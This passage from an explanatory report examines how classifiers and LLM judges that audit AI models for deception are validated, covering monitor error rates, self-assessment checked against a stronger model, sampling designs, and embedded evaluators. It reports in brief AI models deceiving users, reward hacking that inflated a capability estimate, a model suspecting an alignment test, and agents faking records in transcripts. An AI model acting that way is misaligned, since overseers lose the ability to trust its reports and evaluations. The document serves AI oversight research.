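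| False-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor's precision would be 80% for o3 but only 53% for gpt-5-thinking, because real deception is rarer in the newer model. The published rate for gpt-5-thinking could therefore be close to the true rate or several times too high.

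The claim that gpt-5-thinking deceives less than o3 is better supported, since it holds in every row. The main reason to doubt it is that gpt-5-thinking's reasoning might reveal less than o3's. If neither model had any false flags, the monitor's recall would have to fall from 84% on o3 to about 37% on gpt-5-thinking for the two to be equally deceptive. That seems unlikely. In April 2026 OpenAI added results from separate tests of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and on average gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was more revealing than o3's.

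Tests with a known answer also found less deception in gpt-5-thinking than in o3. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, so any reply that claimed to have read one had to be false. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. When OpenAI deliberately broke the models' browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure on very similar tasks, so these results alone might show only that the model had learned to do so in those situations. Monitoring of real traffic suggests that the improvement extended beyond them, though it was smaller in that setting.

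The same card gives more detail on the validation of another grader, which looks for factual errors in replies. People agreed with it on 75% of the claims they assessed. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted errors that the people missed. A grader can be more accurate than its raters, especially if it has web access and checks claims more thoroughly. But inspecting only the disagreements can only raise the grader's estimated accuracy, because it doesn't uncover claims that the grader and the people both got wrong. It also can't reveal errors in claims that the grader never extracted from the reply.

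Selective rereading can affect other results too. In its later card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI investigated a score of 0.868 on hateful content and found that the grader had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. This finding would justify raising GPT-5.5's score relative to earlier models' scores only if someone also checked those models' results for the same error.

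Researchers outside the big laboratories sometimes document their monitors more fully. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of whether models sound more confident when they deceive, publishes the rubric and inputs of its monitor, GPT-5-Nano. The monitor receives the question, the correct answer, the reasoning trace and the final answer, but not the model's stated confidence, so the confidence can't influence the label. A model that considers deceiving and then decides against it doesn't count as deceptive. If the evidence also fits an innocent explanation, the monitor must answer "none", which the rubric defines as insufficient evidence, not a finding of honesty. These rules show that the study will tend to undercount deception. OpenAI could publish the same information about its monitor without revealing any user's conversation.

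### Checking one model against another

In Anthropic's self-assessment method, Claude labels each conversation right after replying, to detect misconduct by users rather than models. The headline validation figures compare these labels with a stronger classifier's, not with human labels. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier labels high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

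Self-assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output after each reply, so it reproduces most of the stronger classifier's flags with much less compute. But the figures don't show how much harmful use either method catches.

An invented example shows how far the 78% can be from the true recall. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier finds 800 of them, misses 200, and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment matches 780 of its 1,000 flags and also flags 1% of the remaining conversations, or 990. In the worst case, the 780 include all 200 of the stronger classifier's false positives and the 990 include none of the harmful conversations it missed, so self-assessment finds 580 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. In the best case, the 780 are all harmful and the 990 include all 200 missed conversations, so self-assessment finds 980,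 although those 200 would count as false positives when measured against the stronger classifier. The published 78% is therefore consistent with a true recall anywhere from 58% to 98%.

The true recall within that range depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and there is good reason to expect that they often do. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes the training. Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded it for correct labels and for priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger model consistently overlooks some kind of fraud, the trained model will probably learn to overlook it too. In the example, if the trained model caught 78% of the 800 cases the stronger model found and none of the 200 the stronger model missed, its true recall would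 be 62%.

Two further results in the report have the same limitation. Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or they may just resemble the reference model more closely. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. This is good evidence that Claude hadn't merely memorised the categories it was trained on. But if a model also supplied the labels for that test, the result shows only that Claude reproduces the reference model's labelling, including any errors, on new topics.

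The best evidence that self-assessment detects real harm comes from outside these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, a single customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These discoveries show that some flags are correct and that the method finds misuse Anthropic's other tools miss. They can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many similar cases all the tools missed.

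To find errors that the two models share, Anthropic would need labels from another source. People could label a random sample of the conversations that neither model flagged, as far as Anthropic's privacy rules allow. Anthropic could also collect cases it learned of in other ways, such as through victims' complaints or police requests, and check how many of them self-assessment had flagged at the time.

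## How much evidence each audit claim needs

People can confirm that one customer misused Claude by reading that customer's conversations, but they need other evidence to show what share of all misuse a classifier catches.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking, for any AI safety evaluation, what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For example, showing that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols isn't direct evidence that it can help a user fix a failed experiment.

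### Four claims

The table applies the second question to four claims that an audit for deception might make.

| Claim | Accuracy against human labels | Agreement between raters | Construct validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This conversation contains deception" | Optional, because a person reads the conversation | Indispensable for borderline cases | A stated definition, plus any evidence it calls for, such as a tool log |
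| "Deception occurs in 2% of conversations" | Indispensable, on a random sample of the audited material | Indispensable | A stated definition; further tests are optional if the claim stays this narrow |
| "Model A deceives less than model B" | Indispensable, for each model separately | Indispensable if the gap is small | Indispensable: evidence that the gap doesn't come from style |
| "The model is safe enough to release" | Indispensable, especially recall for the worst harms | Indispensable | Indispensable: evidence that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use |

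Once someone has read a conversation and the relevant logs, the classifier's error rates no longer matter for the claim that the conversation contains deception, because the classifier was only used to find the conversation. The claim that a conversation is free of deception also requires someone to read it, because an auditor can't infer that from the absence of a flag.

An auditor who reports a rate needs the classifier's error rates to correct the raw count. The auditor could also do without the classifier by having people label a random sample and estimating the rate from their labels.

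A comparison of two models needs the same scenarios, rubric and judge for both. It also needs the judge's error rates for each model separately, because the auditor can't assume they are equal.

The release claim needs the most evidence, some of it unrelated to classifiers. Someone has to decide how much deception is acceptable, and for which uses. The auditor also needs a reason to think that the model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case where this was in doubt. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for hidden aims, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. The release claim doesn't require a ranking against the previous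 model, since a model can be safer than its predecessor and still not safe enough.

### What current guidance asks for

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects its users. OpenAI's playbook is for outside evaluators. So is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Singapore's AI safety institute published it in July 2026. Norman and colleagues' *Reliability without Validity* proposes a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for LLM judges.

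| Guidance | Comparing the judge with people | Construct validity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wellbeing criteria | Compare it with expert labels and report the agreement | Define the construct, cite evidence for it and avoid scoring artefacts |
| OpenAI's playbook | No general requirement, but evaluators should review samples for problems such as cheating | Covers several ways a score can mislead, but not whether a judge's label captures the behaviour |
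| International Network's best practice | Compare them on a representative sample | Justify the tasks and metrics, and discuss their limits |
| Norman and colleagues' protocol | Report kappa or alpha as the main figure | No step |

Anthropic's criteria are the strictest about human labels. They list missing human validation as a common fault, along with "circular" judging, in which a model grades its own outputs or those of related models. Some of Anthropic's published work has the second fault, including the study in which Claude identified the values Claude expressed. The criteria also suggest at least 100 test items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single replies, but they don't specify how many of those items experts should label.

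Under Norman and colleagues' protocol, a team reports a chance-corrected coefficient, runs each comparison in both orders, repeats the whole test at least three times and uses at least two benchmarks. If the judge is highly repeatable, the team also confirms that its position bias is below 10 percentage points before calling it reliable. The two position checks matter only for side-by-side comparisons, and a judge that rates responses as safe because they contain apologies could still pass every step.

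OpenAI's playbook includes an example of human review changing a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

However, the playbook covers claims about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between systems. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in certain ways). The International Network excludes propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. The two documents written for outside evaluators therefore do not address the main question in an audit for deception. Anthropic's November 2026 advice on safety evaluations does address propensity, and it starts from the premise that a safety claim is only as sound as the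 evaluation behind it.

None of this guidance is binding. The International Network based its document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and refers evaluators to it for more detail on objectives and protocols. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Construct validity isn't on that list, although an auditor could argue that a test of the wrong property also fails on external validity.

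### Planning the sample

Suppose an auditor expects a classifier's recall to be about 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of true cases needed:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Call it 140. If 2% of conversations are deceptive, people would have to label about 7,000 randomly drawn conversations to find that many.

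Auditors can estimate a rate with fewer labels if they label a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones, because true cases are much more common among flagged conversations. In an audit of a million conversations with the same proportions as the worked example, 67,000 would be flagged (18,000 of them deceptive) and 933,000 unflagged (2,000 deceptive). Labelling 500 from each group would give a margin of error of roughly 0.5 percentage points for the deception rate. A simple random sample would need about 3,600 labels to do as well.

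The auditor then has to reweight the results. About 135 of the 1,000 labelled conversations would be deceptive, but 13.5% is far too high an estimate of the overall rate because half the sample came from the flagged group. Each labelled conversation from that group represents 134 conversations, and each one from the unflagged group represents 1,866. With 134 deceptive conversations in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the weighted total is about 19,800, or 2.0% of all conversations.

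Labelling more flagged conversations hardly improves the recall estimate, because the missed cases are all unflagged. Even with the best split of labels between flagged and unflagged conversations, a margin of error of 5 points would take about 6,700 labels. If the classifier gives scores, oversampling conversations just below the cut-off can reduce the number of labels needed much further. The next table assumes that 1,800 of the 2,000 missed cases are just below the cut-off.

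| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Deceptive | Each represents | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 67,000 | 300 | 81 | 223 | 18,090 |
| Just below the cut-off | 50,000 | 750 | 27 | 67 | 1,800 |
| All others | 883,000 | 1,050 | 0 | 841 | 0 |

Without weights, recall would seem to be 75% (81 out of 108), but the weighted estimate is 91%. By the usual formula, these 2,100 labels give a margin of error of about 5 points. A random sample with the same margin would take more than three times the work.

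That margin is too optimistic. Even if an auditor finds no deception in 1,050 of the other conversations, there could still be about 2,500 missed cases, which would lower recall to 81%. If the missed cases don't cluster below the cut-off, most of the saving disappears. An auditor can run a small pilot to check whether they do before committing to the design.

Comparing two models can take thousands of human labels. An auditor relying on human labels alone needs about 1,140 randomly drawn conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between deception rates of 2% and 4%. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 from each.

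Labels used to improve the classifier's prompt don't count towards these totals. For test items, the International Network suggests tuning on 70–80% and keeping the other 20–30% for the final result, though it says absolute size matters more than the percentages. If an auditor applied a 70/30 split to human labels, they would need to find about 470 true cases to keep 140 for the final check. It is cheaper to fix the size of the final set first and tune on whatever else the budget allows.

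### What to publish, and when to repeat it

A published validation should disclose enough for a reader to recalculate the main figures and see what they cover:

- the exact claim, the definition, the rubric and the prompt;
- the classifier's model version, settings and cut-off;
- how the auditor chose the items, from what material, and with what weights;
- who the raters were, whether they worked for the developer, and what they could see;
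- all four counts for the classifier and for pairs of raters, by criterion, audited model and language;
- how the auditor treated disputed, discarded and unreadable items;
- any tests of construct validity, including those the classifier failed;
- what the developer redacted or placed out of scope.

Unreadable items can ruin a result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two replies was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software had counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for reply A and hadn't saved the raw outputs, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. They present the result mainly as a warning to keep better logs.

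The same study shows why a new classifier model needs a new check: no one can tell in advance which upgrades will change accuracy. With the replies held fixed, replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next size up raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%. Across four successive MiniMax releases, accuracy never changed by more than about 2 points from one release to the next.

How much work a repeat involves depends on what has changed.

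| Change | What the auditor has to redo |
|---|---|
| New classifier model, prompt or cut-off | Rerun the classifier on the existing labelled sample |
| New rubric or definition | Have people relabel the sample, because the old labels answer a different question |
| New audited model | Have people label a random sample of the new model's conversations |

The first of these takes little enough effort to do on a schedule. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update their hosted models without announcing it, so a classifier can change even when the auditor changes nothing.

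### Who should do the checking

The developer has the transcripts and the staff, but it has an interest in the result. An outsider with only public material is independent but can't label a random sample of private conversations. Embedded evaluators work inside the company but for another organisation, in an attempt to get both access and independence.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. The company says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

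OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This review is very close to the kind of validation an audit classifier needs.

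Critics doubt that the access is sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion.

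Within weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months assessing models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. By December, Apollo's head of research was saying that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outside researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

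Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluator can say whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses an Anthropic risk report. Its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, and they try to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence.

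Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and include no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has labelled any transcripts.

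The work is probably best divided among developers, embedded evaluators and outsiders. Developers can run routine validations, since they change their classifiers often. For any claim a developer publishes to reassure people, an embedded evaluator should draw the random sample and choose the raters, because those choices give the developer the most room to influence the result. Outsiders can test the published rubric and prompt on public conversations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. That would suit this division well, since each claim determines which labels the evaluator has to collect.

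### Would such standards stall urgent audits?

At ten minutes each, 7,000 conversations would take one rater about 1,170 hours. A team of six has roughly 4,000 working hours in four months, so this check would take more than a quarter of their time, or more than half with two raters per conversation. An auditor with a week before a release couldn't do it. An all-or-nothing standard would probably lead to no audit. The International Network acknowledges part of this problem and leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

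An auditor who is short of time can make a weaker claim, such as a lower bound. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, but they could report that agents had faked records in at least 96 transcripts. For a lower bound, auditors have to confirm the cases they count, but they don't have to know how many others the search missed. Warnings therefore usually need less evidence than reassurances. Twelve confirmed cases of sabotage justify alarm even if the classifier's recall is unknown, but a finding of no sabotage is worth little unless the recall is known.

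This reply works better for reports than for decisions. An auditor can narrow a claim, but the company still has to decide whether to release the model. If it releases by default when the evidence is incomplete, the auditor's caution doesn't protect anyone. The company could instead limit the release, for example to a few customers who agree to let people label their conversations. Whether to require this is a question for regulators as much as for auditors.

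Auditors can also do much of the work before the model exists. They can write the rubric, train the raters and test the classifier on conversations from older models, which leaves only the new model's conversations to label. If they have time to label only 300 of these, chosen at random, and none is deceptive, they can report that the deception rate is probably below 1%. That may be enough for a writing assistant, but not for an agent that handles a million tasks a day, where a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 10,000 deceptions daily.
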